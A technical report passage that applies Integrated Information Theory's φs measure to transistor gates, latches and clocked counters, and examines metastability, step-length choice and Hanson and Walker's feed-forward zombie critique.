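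The rule also disqualifies the 2018 black boxes. Two delay units feeding an XOR gate send signals only one way, so their φs as a system is zero. The same holds for the eleven NOR gates that compute a majority. *Intrinsic units* therefore uses a different black-box example, with eight units in two halves of four. Within each half, two units feed a third, all three feed a fourth, and the fourth weakly influences the first two. This loop gives each half a φs of 0.030 ibits, which is enough to satisfy the rule. Without the weak feedback, neither half could be a unit. The system made of the two halves, each read by its third unit over two steps, has a φs of 1.118, while no set of individual units exceeds 0.135.

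### Applying the rule to the gate

None of these papers applies the rule to a transistor circuit. The application below is original. It uses the inverter's simplified component values and rough estimates instead of a full search over all possible units.

The gate's own wires are its output wire and X. An input wire is also the output wire of whichever gate drives it, and it may lead to several other gates. Two macro units cannot share a part, so a gate generally cannot include its input wires. In the settled table above, X and the output do not affect each other, so their φs as a pair is zero and the gate fails the first condition. Including the input wires would not help, because they affect the other two wires but are not affected by them. *A macro agent and its actions* (2020) uses the same reasoning as a shortcut to rule out every set that includes a simulated creature's sensors, because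 their connections to the rest of its network run in one direction.

Real transistors do pass some influence backwards. A transistor's control terminal and the wires at its ends form small capacitors, so a change in the output voltage pushes charge onto the input wires. Suppose, in the gate's favor, that input wire A counts as part of the gate after all, and that B stays at 1, so the gate inverts A. If the coupling is a tenth of the input wire's total capacitance, a 0.7 V swing on the output shifts the input by up to 70 mV. The gate that drives A then removes the disturbance. Even if all of it remained at the end of the step, a valid input would keep 230 mV of its 300 mV margin, and the chance that thermal noise carries it out of range would rise from about 10⁻⁴⁷⁴ to about 10⁻²⁷⁹.

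The φs of this pair of wires is then on the order of 10⁻²⁷⁹ ibits, which is greater than zero, so the pair technically meets the first condition.

It fails the second requirement, that the pair score higher than either wire alone, including at shorter steps. Over a short step, a wire mostly keeps its voltage. A wire's time constant is the time it needs to cover about 63% of the distance to its final voltage. At a step of a tenth of that time, with the voltages divided at 0.35 V and set uniformly within each state as before, an output wire that the transistors are charging stays at 1 if it is already there and has a chance of about 0.105 of reaching 1 if it is at 0. When the wire is at 1, it has a φs of 0.77 ibits on its own under IIT 4.0.

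The output voltage moves by at most 67 millivolts over the same step and passes on a tenth of that to the input wire. This changes the input wire's chance of switching state by about one percentage point, which limits the pair's φs to roughly 0.01 ibits. The output wire alone has a φs more than fifty times higher.

The gate's own two wires, X and the output, also have little integrated information as a pair. Current through the upper transistor links them more strongly than capacitance does, but it moves either wire only slightly in so short a step. When both inputs are 0, X is cut off and holds its charge almost perfectly, so X alone has a φs close to 1 ibit at any step up to about a nanosecond. That is the highest φs of any part of the gate in that state, although designers ignore this leftover charge.

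Weak feedback was enough for the published black box because its units had almost no influence on their own next states. Wires in a chip store charge, so each strongly influences its own next state, and a weak loop between them cannot outweigh that influence. The comparison is less clear under the revised measure. A settled wire is almost certain to keep its state, so the single wires and the pair all score close to zero, and which scores highest depends on error rates that nobody could measure.

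The gate fails as a unit when it is treated as a group of parts, but its output wire can still be a unit on its own because it has no parts to compare it with. The wire follows the four-row gate-level table exactly when it is read once every ten picoseconds. A modeller can therefore keep using that table as long as the unit it describes is one wire and not four transistors.

X then becomes a background part, which is outside the units but can carry influence between them over a long step. The 2026 rule assigns each background part to at most one unit and replaces the signals it receives from other units with noise. This does not affect X, because X serves only its own gate.

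A NAND gate no longer computes NAND if the whole gate is placed in the background. If inputs A and B come from two different flip-flops and the gate is assigned to A's flip-flop, a coin toss replaces B. The output is then always 1 when A is 0, and is 1 half the time when A is 1, whatever value the second flip-flop holds. To keep the gate's logic, the modeller has to list its output wire as a unit, which is possible with a time step of picoseconds but not with a step of one clock cycle.

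## A latch: one bit held by two inverters

A NAND gate fails as a unit because almost none of its output comes back to it. A latch has this feedback. In its simplest form it consists of two inverters, each taking the other's output as its input. If the left wire, L, is at 0.7 V, one inverter holds the right wire, R, at 0 V, and the other inverter then holds L at 0.7 V. The opposite arrangement is just as stable, so the circuit can store one bit. Below, "10" means that L is 1 and R is 0, and "01" means the reverse. A few extra transistors connect the wires to the outside when the processor writes a new value and disconnect them afterwards.

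The loop also corrects small disturbances. If a neighbouring wire knocks L from 0.7 V down to 0.5 V, R stays at 0 V, because the simplified inverter from the earlier examples outputs zero for any input above 0.4 V. The other inverter, which takes R as its input, then charges L back to 0.7 V.

### Two units updated together

The obvious model has two units, L and R, each of which takes the opposite of the other's value at every step.

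| Present state (L, R) | Next state |
|---|---|
| 01 | 01 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 00 | 11 |
| 11 | 00 |

Under IIT 4.0, this pair has a φs of 2 ibits in all four of its states. The next state is certain and would otherwise have a one in four chance, which gives 2 ibits before any cut. Cutting one connection makes one wire's next value equally likely to be 0 or 1 and removes 1 ibit, and cutting both removes 2. The loss per connection is the same either way, so the tie rule selects the larger loss, 2 ibits. Each wire alone has a φs of zero, because at this step its next value depends only on the other wire.

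The first two rows describe a latch correctly, but the last two do not. According to the table, a latch set to 00 alternates between 11 and 00 indefinitely. A real latch does not, because its wires change voltage gradually, with no common signal to time them. When an experimenter holds both wires at 0 V and then releases them, both start to charge. Once they pass 0.3 V, each inverter begins to reduce its output in response to the other, and the two wires settle near 0.35 V, where each inverter's output equals its input.

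### Metastability

A latch balanced in this way is metastable. Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, compares it to a golf ball that has stopped on top of a ridge, where the slightest disturbance will send it down one side or the other.

Two short equations describe how the latch leaves this state. Let L and R now stand for the wires' voltages measured from the balance point, g for the gain of each inverter, and T for the time constant of each wire. Near the balance point,

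T × dL/dt = −gR − L and T × dR/dt = −gL − R.

Adding the equations shows that the sum L + R shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) in every interval T/(g + 1), which is why a latch released from 00 or 11 goes to the middle instead of oscillating. Subtracting them shows that the difference L − R grows by a factor of e in every interval T/(g − 1), which engineers call τ. *Metastability*, a draft textbook chapter, derives the same two exponentials and notes that the sum is negligible in normal operation, since the two wires nearly always carry opposite values.

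Because the growth is exponential, the time a latch takes to reach a clear 0 or 1 depends on the logarithm of its starting difference. Ginosar estimates τ at 10 picoseconds for a 28-nanometre process, which is longer than it would be for a latch made from the simplified inverters. With that value, and taking 0.1 V as the end of metastability, a latch takes 46 picoseconds to resolve from a starting difference of 1 millivolt, 115 from a microvolt and 184 from a nanovolt. If the difference were exactly zero and there were no noise, the latch would never resolve. Nobody knows the starting difference in advance, so designers use the probability that a metastable latch is still metastable after a time t, which is e^(−t/τ). After one clock cycle of 330 picoseconds, that is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

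This problem occurs constantly in ordinary chips. A flip-flop can become metastable if its input changes within a short window around the clock edge. In Ginosar's example, the window is 20 picoseconds, the clock runs at 1 gigahertz, and the input changes 100 million times a second, independently of the clock. The flip-flop then becomes metastable two million times a second. The usual remedy is a second flip-flop that reads the first one a full cycle later, by which time the first has almost certainly settled. With τ at 10 picoseconds, Ginosar puts the average time between failures at 4 × 10²⁹ years.

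No design can remove the problem altogether. *Metastability* explains a theorem by Marino that covers any circuit with two stable states, under mild assumptions about its physics. Some starting conditions lead to 0 and others to 1, and the voltage at any later time varies continuously with the starting condition. So however long one waits, each voltage between those for 0 and 1 has some starting condition that leads to it.

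### Half the time each way

If the modeller keeps L and R as two units but lengthens the time step to a clock cycle, the latch has time to settle. The states 01 and 10 still lead to themselves. From 00 or 11, noise sends a latch with identical inverters to 01 or 10 with equal probability.

| Next state, starting from 00 or 11 | Real latch | Product of the wires' separate chances |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0.25 |
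| 01 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.25 |

Each wire on its own ends at 1 half the time, so multiplying the probabilities gives 0.25 for each of the four outcomes. But two of those outcomes never occur in the latch, so the model violates conditional independence.

The PyPhi software returns an error when given such a table. *Conditional Independence*, a page of PyPhi's documentation, gives the example of two units that keep their values when they agree and have an even chance of swapping them when they differ. Converting that table to a list of each unit's separate chances and back replaces the two entries of 0.5 with four of 0.25, as in the last column above. Another page, *Transition probability matrix conventions*, warns that this conversion can lose information. For two units, a full table contains twelve independent numbers and the unit-by-unit list only eight.

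Every fully deterministic table satisfies the rule, so the software accepts the table in which a latch oscillates for ever, even though it rejects the physically correct one.

If a modeller used the converted table anyway, a latch set to 00 would stay there a quarter of the time. When storing a bit, the latch would have a φs of 0.55 ibits under IIT 4.0, compared with 2 ibits in the oscillating model.

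PyPhi's documentation calls this kind of failure "instantaneous causality" and says that some further variable must explain the dependence. In its example, a third unit C acts as a coin, and the other two swap when C is ON. The three-unit table satisfies the rule. In a latch, though, the dependence arises because the two inverters pass changes back and forth many times within one step, amplifying a difference of a few millivolts. Adding a unit for that difference would not help, because setting the voltages of L and R already sets the difference. A unit for the noise would influence the latch without being influenced by it, so it could belong only to the background. IIT works out a system's causes by averaging over the background separately for each unit and multiplying the results, as Albantakis and colleagues specify, and this removes the correlation again.

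A much shorter time step would restore independence, because neither wire would have time to respond to a change in the other. But the labels 0 and 1 would not be enough to predict what happens next. For example, two latches with both wires just below 0.35 V are both in state 00, but one may be about to become 01 and the other 10.

The even split assumes identical inverters, but small transistors are never quite identical. If one inverter switches at 0.38 V and the other at 0.35 V, as in an earlier example, the balance point shifts, and a latch released from 00 starts about 40 millivolts to one side of it. Thermal noise in the voltage difference between the wires is only about 10 millivolts, so the latch goes to the same side all but a few times in a hundred thousand, whether it starts from 00 or from 11. The table becomes almost deterministic and almost satisfies conditional independence.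 The φs of the pair now depends on the stored bit. It is about 2 ibits for the value the latch does not favour, because each wire needs the other to keep it there, and about zero for the favoured value, because the latch would end there whichever connection was cut.

### One unit with two states

Treating the latch as a single unit with two states avoids most of these difficulties. One unit has no joint distribution to factor, and its states are the latch's two stable conditions, 10 and 01. An experimenter can set the unit the way a processor writes a bit, by holding one wire at 0 V or 0.7 V until the other settles at the opposite voltage.

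It is less clear what the unit consists of. The two wires cannot form a macro unit, for the same reason that the NAND gate could not. With a time step of a tenth of a wire's time constant, the pair scores about 0.1 ibits under IIT 4.0, against 0.77 for a single wire. The modeller can instead take one wire as the unit and treat the other as part of its background. The background wire still carries the influence that lets the first wire hold its value over a long step.

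| Description of a latch that stores a bit | φs under IIT 4.0, in ibits |
|---|---|
| Two units updated together, which would oscillate from 00 | 2 |
| Two units, long step, converted to satisfy independence | 0.55 |
| Two units, long step, mismatched inverters | About 2 or about 0, depending on the bit |
| One unit, long step | 1 |

### Differentiation and specification

Under the 2025 revision, every value in that table falls to zero or almost zero. Mayner and colleagues rename IIT 4.0's intrinsic information "intrinsic specification" and add a second quantity, intrinsic differentiation, for the alternatives that a system leaves open to itself. If the favoured next state has probability p, and its average probability over all present states is q, then

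- specification is p × log₂(p/q), the formula of IIT 4.0;
- differentiation is −log₂ p, which is zero when the next state is certain and grows as it becomes less likely.

Intrinsic information is the smaller of the two. The method repeats the comparison for the previous state and again keeps the smaller result. φs is then the smallest of three numbers: this intrinsic information, the loss on the cause side when the system is cut, and the loss on the effect side. The search for the weakest cut is unchanged. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) points out that a deterministic system may lose a great deal when cut and still have a φs of zero, because its next state is certain. For example, the oscillating pair of inverters loses 2 ibits when cut, but its φs under the revision is zero.

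A single unit has no parts to separate, so its φs is its intrinsic information. For a unit that keeps its state with probability p at each step and switches otherwise, q is one half and the cause side gives the same values as the effect side. For p above one half, φs is the smaller of p × log₂(2p) and −log₂ p. The first rises with p and the second falls, so φs reaches its maximum of 0.427 ibits where they are equal, at p = 0.744.

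| Chance of keeping the bit over one step | φs, IIT 4.0 | φs, 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| 0.744 | 0.427 | 0.427 |
| 0.9 | 0.763 | 0.152 |
| 0.99 | 0.976 | 0.0145 |
| 1 − 10⁻²⁰ | Almost exactly 1 | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two measures agree up to the peak and differ beyond it. A bit that never fails has the maximum φs under IIT 4.0 and zero under the revision. For small error rates, the revised φs is the error rate divided by the natural logarithm of 2.

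An error rate of 10⁻²⁰ per cycle is probably higher than the true rate in a working chip. At three billion cycles a second, one bit would flip about once in a thousand years, but a million such bits would produce a flip about every nine hours, which few customers would accept.

Combining many reliable bits does not raise φs much. When units fail independently, their differentiation adds up, so a billion latches with this error rate have a total of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ ibits. The φs of any system built from them cannot exceed that total, however the designer connects them.

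To reach a higher φs as they grow, systems need a less predictable next state. Mayner and colleagues consider n units that go to one favoured state with probability p and spread the remaining probability evenly over all the others. The value of p that maximises intrinsic information falls as n rises. It is 1/2 for three units, giving 1 ibit; 1/4 for ten units, giving 2 ibits; and 1/8 for 27 units, giving 3 ibits. Under IIT 4.0, a deterministic system of 27 units could have 27 ibits.

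### Why the authors want a perfect bit to score zero

The lower value for reliable hardware follows from an argument about single units. Mayner and colleagues describe a unit that copies its own state without error, as a perfect latch does. If the unit is at 1 and nobody intervenes, it has always been at 1 and always will be. In their view, it cannot make a difference to itself, because its present state has no alternative to rule out. An experimenter could set the unit to 1 or 0, see it stay there, and conclude that each state has its own effect. But IIT requires causal power to exist for the system itself, and they think the earlier formula measured only half of that requirement.

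They take the smaller of the two quantities instead of an average because, under a principle already in IIT 4.0, something that must meet several requirements in order to exist does so only to the degree that it meets the least satisfied one. A coin toss has alternatives but favours none of them, so it too scores zero. They also point to research suggesting that brains operate between rigid order and randomness, and to a connection with free will, in which differentiation stands for having alternatives and specification for choosing one.

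The argument about the copying unit has a weak point. It rules out comparison with a state that the unit would never enter by itself, but specification still depends on that comparison, because q is an average over all the states in which an experimenter could place the unit. One half of the formula therefore relies on interventions that the argument for the other half excludes. Mayner and colleagues could answer that the two halves express different requirements, and that what a state does can only be judged against what other states would have done. That reply is reasonable, but it does not show that a system needs a chance of error before its alternatives count as its own.

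Most flips in a latch come from outside disturbances, such as particle strikes and switching in nearby wires, so a latch beside a busy wire would have a higher φs than an identical one in a quieter part of the chip. Mayner and colleagues partly accept this. They write that differentiation is not the same as randomness, and that it can arise in a macro unit from fluctuations in its background and from the many detailed configurations that correspond to one macro state. They do not treat such fluctuations as noise added from outside. But the theory then implies that a worse-shielded latch has more existence "for itself".

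### Longer steps and forbidden states

The tiny value in the table is for one step length, and the revision gives a higher value for a longer one. Over many steps, small chances of error accumulate, so the probability that the bit has kept its value falls from 1 towards 0.5, passing 0.744 on the way. A bit with a 1% error rate per step reaches 0.744 after about 35 steps, so reading it once every 35 steps raises its φs from 0.0145 to about 0.42 ibits.

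IIT's rule for choosing a grain therefore favours the longer step. For a bit that has an error rate of 10⁻²⁰ per cycle and is never rewritten, the best step lasts about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ seconds (380 years) and gives a φs of 0.427 ibits. IIT 4.0 instead favours the shorter step, because each added cycle gives the bit more time to fail. In a running processor, other circuits overwrite most latches long before 380 years have passed, and a table for so long a step would have to include those circuits.

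Equal weighting of states, which IIT requires, can have an even larger effect. Suppose a modeller treats both wires as one macro unit and reads its state from L. State 1 then covers two combinations, 10 and 11. The first is stable, and with matched inverters the second is equally likely to settle either way, so the unit keeps its state with probability (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. The same holds for state 0. Under the revised measure, φs is 0.415 ibits, very close to the maximum for a single unit, and the physical error rate hardly affects it. Almost all of the unit's chance of switching comes from 11 and 00, which designers take care to keep the latch out of. Under IIT 4.0, the rule for macro units excludes this description. Under the revised measure, the short-step scores that the rule compares are all close to zero, so whether the rule excludes it depends on tiny error rates.

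## A two-bit counter: the clock and the length of an update step

A processor keeps its working data in registers, which keep the same values for most of each clock cycle and then change together. A modeller who applies IIT to registers has to decide how to treat the clock and how long an update step should last. A two-bit counter is about the smallest circuit in which both decisions matter. It stores two bits, Q0 and Q1, and repeats a sequence of four states, one per clock cycle.

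### What happens between two clock edges

The usual design is the binary counter, in which Q0 flips at every clock edge and Q1 flips only if Q0 was 1 just before the edge. The rules are Q0' = NOT Q0 and Q1' = Q1 XOR Q0, where a prime marks the value after the edge. With Q0 as the ones bit and Q1 as the twos bit, the stored number cycles through 0, 1, 2 and 3.

Each bit sits in a flip-flop, which consists of two latches in a row. While the clock is low, the input latch follows the flip-flop's input and the output latch holds the old value. When the clock rises, the input latch closes and holds its value, and the output latch opens and passes that value on. A single latch would not work because it would stay open for half of each cycle, and Q0, whose inverse feeds its own input, would keep flipping during that time.

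On a 3 gigahertz chip, one cycle of the counter might go as follows, in picoseconds after the edge:

- 0: the clock rises, and both flip-flops capture the values at their inputs.
- 30: the flip-flops' outputs show the new values.
- 50: the XOR gate has settled, and both inputs carry the values for the next edge.
- 315: the inputs must be steady from here on. The last 15 picoseconds are the set-up time, which the input latch needs because a latch that closes on a changing voltage can become metastable.
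- 330: the clock rises again.

The circuit works if the clock period is longer than the sum of the flip-flop's delay, the delay of the slowest path through the gates, and the set-up time. Here the sum is 30 + 20 + 15 = 65 picoseconds, far below the clock period of 330 picoseconds. Processor designers use up the spare time with longer chains of gates.

A flip-flop also needs a steady input for a few picoseconds after the clock edge, a period called the hold time. New outputs take 30 picoseconds to appear, so each flip-flop captures the other's old value, and a modeller can treat the two bits as changing at the same instant.

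### Two counters with the same cycle

The simplest way to treat the clock is to make each update step one clock cycle long. The units are then the two flip-flops, and the clock does not appear in the table. This is black-boxing in time, since the modeller reads each unit at one moment of the cycle and ignores the rest. Marshall and colleagues (2018) place black boxes and coarse-grained units at opposite ends of a continuum. For a register bit, black-boxing and coarse-graining agree because the bit has the same value for nearly the whole cycle.

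A twisted counter also passes through four states, but its rules are Q0' = NOT Q1 and Q1' = Q0. It needs no gates between the flip-flops, since a latch holds both its bit and the inverse.

| Place in the cycle | Binary counter (Q0, Q1) | Twisted counter (Q0, Q1) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| C | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| D | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

The binary counter has a φs of zero under IIT 4.0. Q0 influences Q1, but Q1 does not influence Q0, so cutting the connection from Q1 to Q0 changes nothing. Each flip-flop on its own has a φs of 1 ibit, because its present value determines its next value given the other flip-flop's value. The binary counter is therefore two one-bit complexes.

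In the twisted counter, each flip-flop influences the other. The calculation is the same as for the pair of inverters that updated together, and φs is again 2 ibits. Neither flip-flop has any φs alone, because its next value does not depend on its present one, so the pair is the complex. Its Φ is also 2 ibits, 1 for each bit, because no two of the causes and effects the bits specify agree on the state of a shared unit.

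The counters differ only in which pair of bits stands for C and which for D. If A is always 00, the other three states can be labeled in six ways. Four of them give one-way influence and a φs of zero for the pair, and two give the twisted counter or its mirror image, with 2 ibits. An XOR gate outside the twisted counter, fed by both of its bits, outputs the binary counter's Q0, and Q1 is the same in both counters. With that gate added, nobody could tell from the outputs alone which counter produced them.

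Under the revised measure of Mayner and colleagues, both counters score zero if they never fail. If each bit has an error rate of 10⁻²⁰ per cycle, the twisted counter has a φs of about 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ ibits.

### The clock as background or as a unit

If the candidate system is the register, the clock belongs to the background, and the result depends on the clock's state at that moment. Suppose a step lasts 10 picoseconds, so a clock cycle has 33 steps, and the clock is active only in the step that contains the rising edge. In each step, a register bit takes the value at its input if the clock is active and otherwise keeps its current value.

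At 32 of the 33 steps the clock is inactive, and each bit keeps its present value. Cutting the connections between bits therefore changes nothing, so any set of two or more bits has a φs of zero, whatever logic connects them. Under IIT 4.0, a 64-bit register is then 64 separate complexes with 1 ibit each. Including the gates as units does not change this, because the bits still drive the gates but no gate can drive a bit until the clock becomes active.

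The preprint and published versions of IIT 4.0 give different results for the one active step. In the preprint, Albantakis and colleagues fix the background in its present state throughout the analysis. With the clock fixed as active, the twisted counter's bits follow their one-cycle rules over this short step, and φs is 2 ibits. The published version works out causes from the background's possible earlier states, a rule that also mattered for the latch. At the active step, the bits have integrated effects but separate causes, because the clock was inactive one step earlier. One step later, they have integrated causes but separate effects. φs is the smaller of the cause and effect values, so it is zero at all 33 steps.

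The remaining option is to make the clock part of the system. One two-state unit is not enough, because the clock's present voltage does not show how long ago the last edge was. Keeping track of 33 positions in the cycle takes at least six two-state units. These units influence the register bits, but the register bits do not influence them, so every set that contains both clock units and register bits has a φs of zero. The clock units could form a complex of their own. A published 117-unit model of a small computer includes units for a clock.

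| Role of the clock | Step | φs with the twisted counter's two bits, IIT 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Time grid | One cycle | 2 |
| Background, inactive | 10 ps | 0 |
| Background, active (preprint) | 10 ps | 2 |
| Background, active (published version) | 10 ps | 0 |
| Units in the same system as the bits | 10 ps | 0 |

The last row is more complicated for real chips. To save power, designers often let a register bit switch off the clock signal to an idle block, a technique called clock gating. A register then affects the block's clock wire, which drives other registers, so influence can run in a loop.

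Clock gating also complicates the choice of time grid. If the clock to the twisted counter stops, the one-cycle table no longer describes what the circuit will do. Over any step within the pause, each bit keeps its value, so the pair's φs is zero instead of 2 ibits, even though only a signal outside the system has changed.

### Memory within a cycle

The objection about memory applies directly to clocked circuits. Barrett and Mediano first made it against IIT 3.0, and Barrett and colleagues extended it to φs in IIT 4.0. Setting a system's present state does not fix its earlier states, so if the next state also depends on those, its probability is undefined. They argue that a single grain with memory is enough to leave the maximum over all grains undefined.

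If a modeller uses 10-picosecond steps but lists only the counter's two register bits, the register's current value does not fix the probabilities of its next value. For example, a counter at 1 that last changed five steps ago will certainly still be at 1 at the next step, but one that last changed 33 steps ago will certainly move to 2.

The modeller could average over the clock's position and treat the register as changing with probability 1/33 at each step. In the binary counter, the resulting table violates conditional independence. When the count goes from 1 to 2, both bits flip together or neither does, but multiplying their separate probabilities gives about a 6% chance that exactly one flips. In the twisted counter, only one bit changes at each edge, so the averaged table satisfies conditional independence, but the counter's φs is still zero. The favoured next state is "no change",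 with probability 32/33, and the connection that is about to cause a change only makes that state less likely, so cutting it loses nothing. The averaged table also describes the counter poorly, because it gives only about a 1% chance that successive changes are exactly 33 steps apart, as they always are in the circuit.

Barrett and Mediano considered repairing the formula by including the past. The experimenter would treat all earlier states as independent and equally likely, and check whether the result settles down as the history gets longer. They rejected this as a general solution because it fails for systems whose long-run behaviour depends on where they started, such as the wandering number in their example. It also fails for the register, for a different reason. When a counter runs undisturbed, the clock's position can be worked out from the time of the counter's last change. But if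 an experimenter forces the bits into new values at every step, the history shows only what the experimenter did and, however long it is, can't be used to tell when the next edge will come.

Kleiner and Tull present their general formulation as freeing IIT from assumptions that Barrett and Mediano had identified. One of their suggestions is to work with whole future trajectories as well as the next state. Barrett and colleagues reply that the calculation still has to predict one part of a system without knowing the present state of another part. A uniform distribution over that other part's present state does not specify its past, so the prediction remains undefined if the dynamics have memory.

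### One step per cycle

With one update step per clock cycle, the register values at one edge fix the values at the next, apart from rare errors, so the dependence on earlier states disappears. After an edge, the gates compute new outputs from the register values alone, and the timing condition guarantees that they finish before the next edge. Earlier voltages on the gates' wires can affect how quickly the gates settle, as the leftover charge inside the NAND gate did, but not what the flip-flops capture.

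The timing condition makes the circuit reliable and also makes its one-cycle description Markovian. If the binary counter ran with a period of 50 picoseconds, Q1's flip-flop would sometimes capture the XOR output while it was still changing. The captured value would then depend partly on the gate's previous output, and so on an earlier state of the register.

The register values alone are Markovian only if the step is a whole number of clock cycles. If a step lasts one and a half cycles, for example, steps alternately contain one edge and two edges. The binary counter then reads 0, 1, 3, 0, 2, 3, 1, 2 and back to 0. A reading of 1 is followed by 3 the first time and by 2 the second, so the present reading does not determine the next.

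φs can change sharply when the update step changes from one whole number of clock cycles to another. After two cycles, each bit of the twisted counter has flipped, so its value depends only on its own earlier value.

| Step length, in cycles | Twisted counter's next values | φs of the pair, IIT 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NOT Q1, Q0 | 2 |
| 2 | NOT Q0, NOT Q1 | 0 |
| 3 | Q1, NOT Q0 | 2 |
| 4 | Q0, Q1 | 0 |

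The pattern repeats every four cycles, so in a circuit without errors, every odd number of cycles ties for the highest value. Even a tiny error rate breaks the tie in favour of one cycle, because errors accumulate over longer steps. Under the revised measure, however, errors raise the value at first, as they did for the latch. With an error rate of 10⁻²⁰ per cycle, the pair reaches its maximum of about 0.75 ibits at a step of about 320 years if that step contains an odd number of cycles. If the number is even, the value is zero.

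Choosing one step per cycle gives φs a definite value for that description and allows a fair comparison with steps of other whole numbers of cycles. It does not answer Barrett and Mediano's claim about the maximum over all grains, because steps of 10 picoseconds and one and a half cycles are still possible grains.

IIT's defenders could reply that those descriptions are not candidates. Albantakis and colleagues assume a complete description of the system, in which setting the system to a state gives the same next-state probabilities as observing it in that state. A description of the counter that leaves out the clock is incomplete. This reply works well for the simplified register bit, where adding the clock's position removes the memory, but it is less convincing for the physical circuit. At steps of a few picoseconds, a wire's 0 or 1 does not show how far its voltage has moved, so many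 descriptions that include every wire and the clock also have memory. If the theory excluded all of them, it would select one step per cycle partly because most of the finer descriptions had been ruled out, and not because one step per cycle had a higher φs.

### Hanson and Walker's circuits

Two circuits with the same cycle but different values of Φ are also the basis of an argument against IIT as a whole. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, looked for pairs of systems that go through matching states, one with feedback and one without. A philosophical zombie is something that behaves exactly like a conscious being but has no experience.

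Hanson and Walker began with the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, a 1960s result showing that every machine with a finite number of states has an equivalent whose parts influence one another in one direction only. The equivalent is usually larger, so a defender of IIT could say that Φ reflects how efficiently a system does its work. They ruled out that reply by keeping the number of bits the same.

The method divides the states into two equal groups so that all the states in a group lead into the same group. One bit records the group, and its next value depends only on its current value. The method then halves each group in the same way for the next bit, until each state has its own label. In the four-state cycle, A and C lead to B and D, which lead back to A and C. The bit that records the group therefore flips at every step, and the result is the binary counter.

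The 2019 paper gives two examples. One is an AND gate and an OR gate, each taking input from both. Its equivalent without feedback is an OR gate and a bit that copies itself. The other example has an XOR gate and two XNOR gates, which output 1 when their inputs match. Its equivalent without feedback has a bit that always flips, a bit that never changes, and a bit that copies the unchanging one. Using IIT 3.0, Hanson and Walker report a Φ above zero for the AND–OR pair in every state and for the three-gate system in every state it can reach. Both equivalents have a Φ of zero.

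Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, applied the argument to clocked hardware. They designed two versions of a tollbooth that raises its barrier after eight quarters, so it needs a cycle of eight states, A to H. Each version has three JK flip-flops. A JK flip-flop stores one bit, and at each clock signal its two inputs, J and K, determine whether it keeps the bit, sets it to 0, sets it to 1 or flips it. The barrier responds to 000, so both versions use that label for state A.

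| State | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 000 | 110 | 010 | 101 | 111 | 011 | 001 | 100 |
| Labels from their method | 000 | 100 | 010 | 110 | 001 | 101 | 011 | 111 |

With the random labels, every flip-flop depends on the others, and the PyPhi software gave a Φ above zero in all eight states. With the labels from their method, the first bit always flips, the second flips when the first is 1, and the third flips when the first two are both 1. The first two bits are the binary counter above. Φ was zero in all eight states with these labels.

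The contrast is less simple under IIT 4.0, according to a calculation made for this report from the circuits' published rules. The AND–OR pair has a φs of zero in every state it can reach. For example, when the AND gate is at 0 it stays at 0 whatever the OR gate does, so severing the connection from the OR gate to it loses nothing. The three-bit tollbooth with random labels has a φs of zero in six of its eight states. In state H, changing the middle bit has no effect on the next value of either other bit, so cutting its outputs loses nothing. In states D and G, the three bits together have a φs of 0.415 ibits, but a pair of bits inside the circuit has 2 ibits, so the exclusion rule picks the pair. The two designs still differ, in that the tollbooth has a two-bit complex in some states and the circuit built by their method never has a complex larger than one bit.

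### Whether the difference is arbitrary

Hanson and Walker describe a machine at two levels. The first is a list of abstract states and the order in which they follow one another, with no reference to bits. The second gives each state a binary label, which determines how the bits must depend on one another. The two tollbooths have the same abstract description but different labels, and Φ depends on the labels.

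Nobody can observe another system's consciousness directly, so an experimenter has to infer it from something else. If the inference rests on behaviour, such as people's reports or whether they are asleep, it must be the same for both tollbooths, because they behave identically. IIT makes different predictions for the two, so at least one prediction is wrong, and Hanson and Walker count the theory as already falsified. If the experimenter instead infers the difference from the labels, the inference uses the same facts as IIT's prediction, so the two can never disagree and the theory is unfalsifiable.

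They conclude that a scientific measure of consciousness must have the same value for any two systems with matching state diagrams. One example they offer is group complexity, which measures how complex a computation is after converting the machine into an equivalent one without feedback. However, they doubt that a single number of this kind could capture what experience is like.

They also object that if Φ depends on how an organism's brain represents a computation and not on the computation itself, there is no reason to expect natural selection to favour a high Φ. Their own results weaken this objection. They accept that feedback usually goes with efficiency, and that some computations with eight states cannot run on three bits without feedback. In such cases, selection for a small brain would also select for feedback, although not for Φ as such.

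Proponents of IIT reply that the two circuits are different physical systems. Albantakis and colleagues define a physical system by how its units would respond to every intervention. Because their theory starts from experience rather than behaviour or function, it doesn't imply that two systems with the same behaviour must have the same experience. An experimenter can detect the physical difference between the counters by flipping Q1 just before a clock edge. This always changes Q0's next value in the twisted counter but never in the binary counter, because the two are wired differently.

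A modeller also cannot turn one counter into the other by describing it differently. In the twisted counter, one could define a variable P that is 1 when Q0 and Q1 differ. P flips every cycle, and Q1' = Q1 XOR P. These are the binary counter's rules, which give a φs of zero. IIT does not allow this description because P is built from both bits, so it shares Q1 with the other unit, and two units cannot share a part. Without that rule, the same circuit would have a φs of both 2 ibits and zero at the same step length.

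The reply deals with the charge that the labels are arbitrary, at least once the units are settled. Hanson and Walker go further and say that nothing below the level of the labels can affect Φ, so it does not matter which gates implement the rules. This is true only if the flip-flops are the units and a step is one clock cycle. But IIT requires a search over finer units and shorter steps, where the gates and wires matter. At a 10-picosecond step with the clock inactive, each tollbooth consists of three bits that keep their own values, and the two tollbooths have the same φs.

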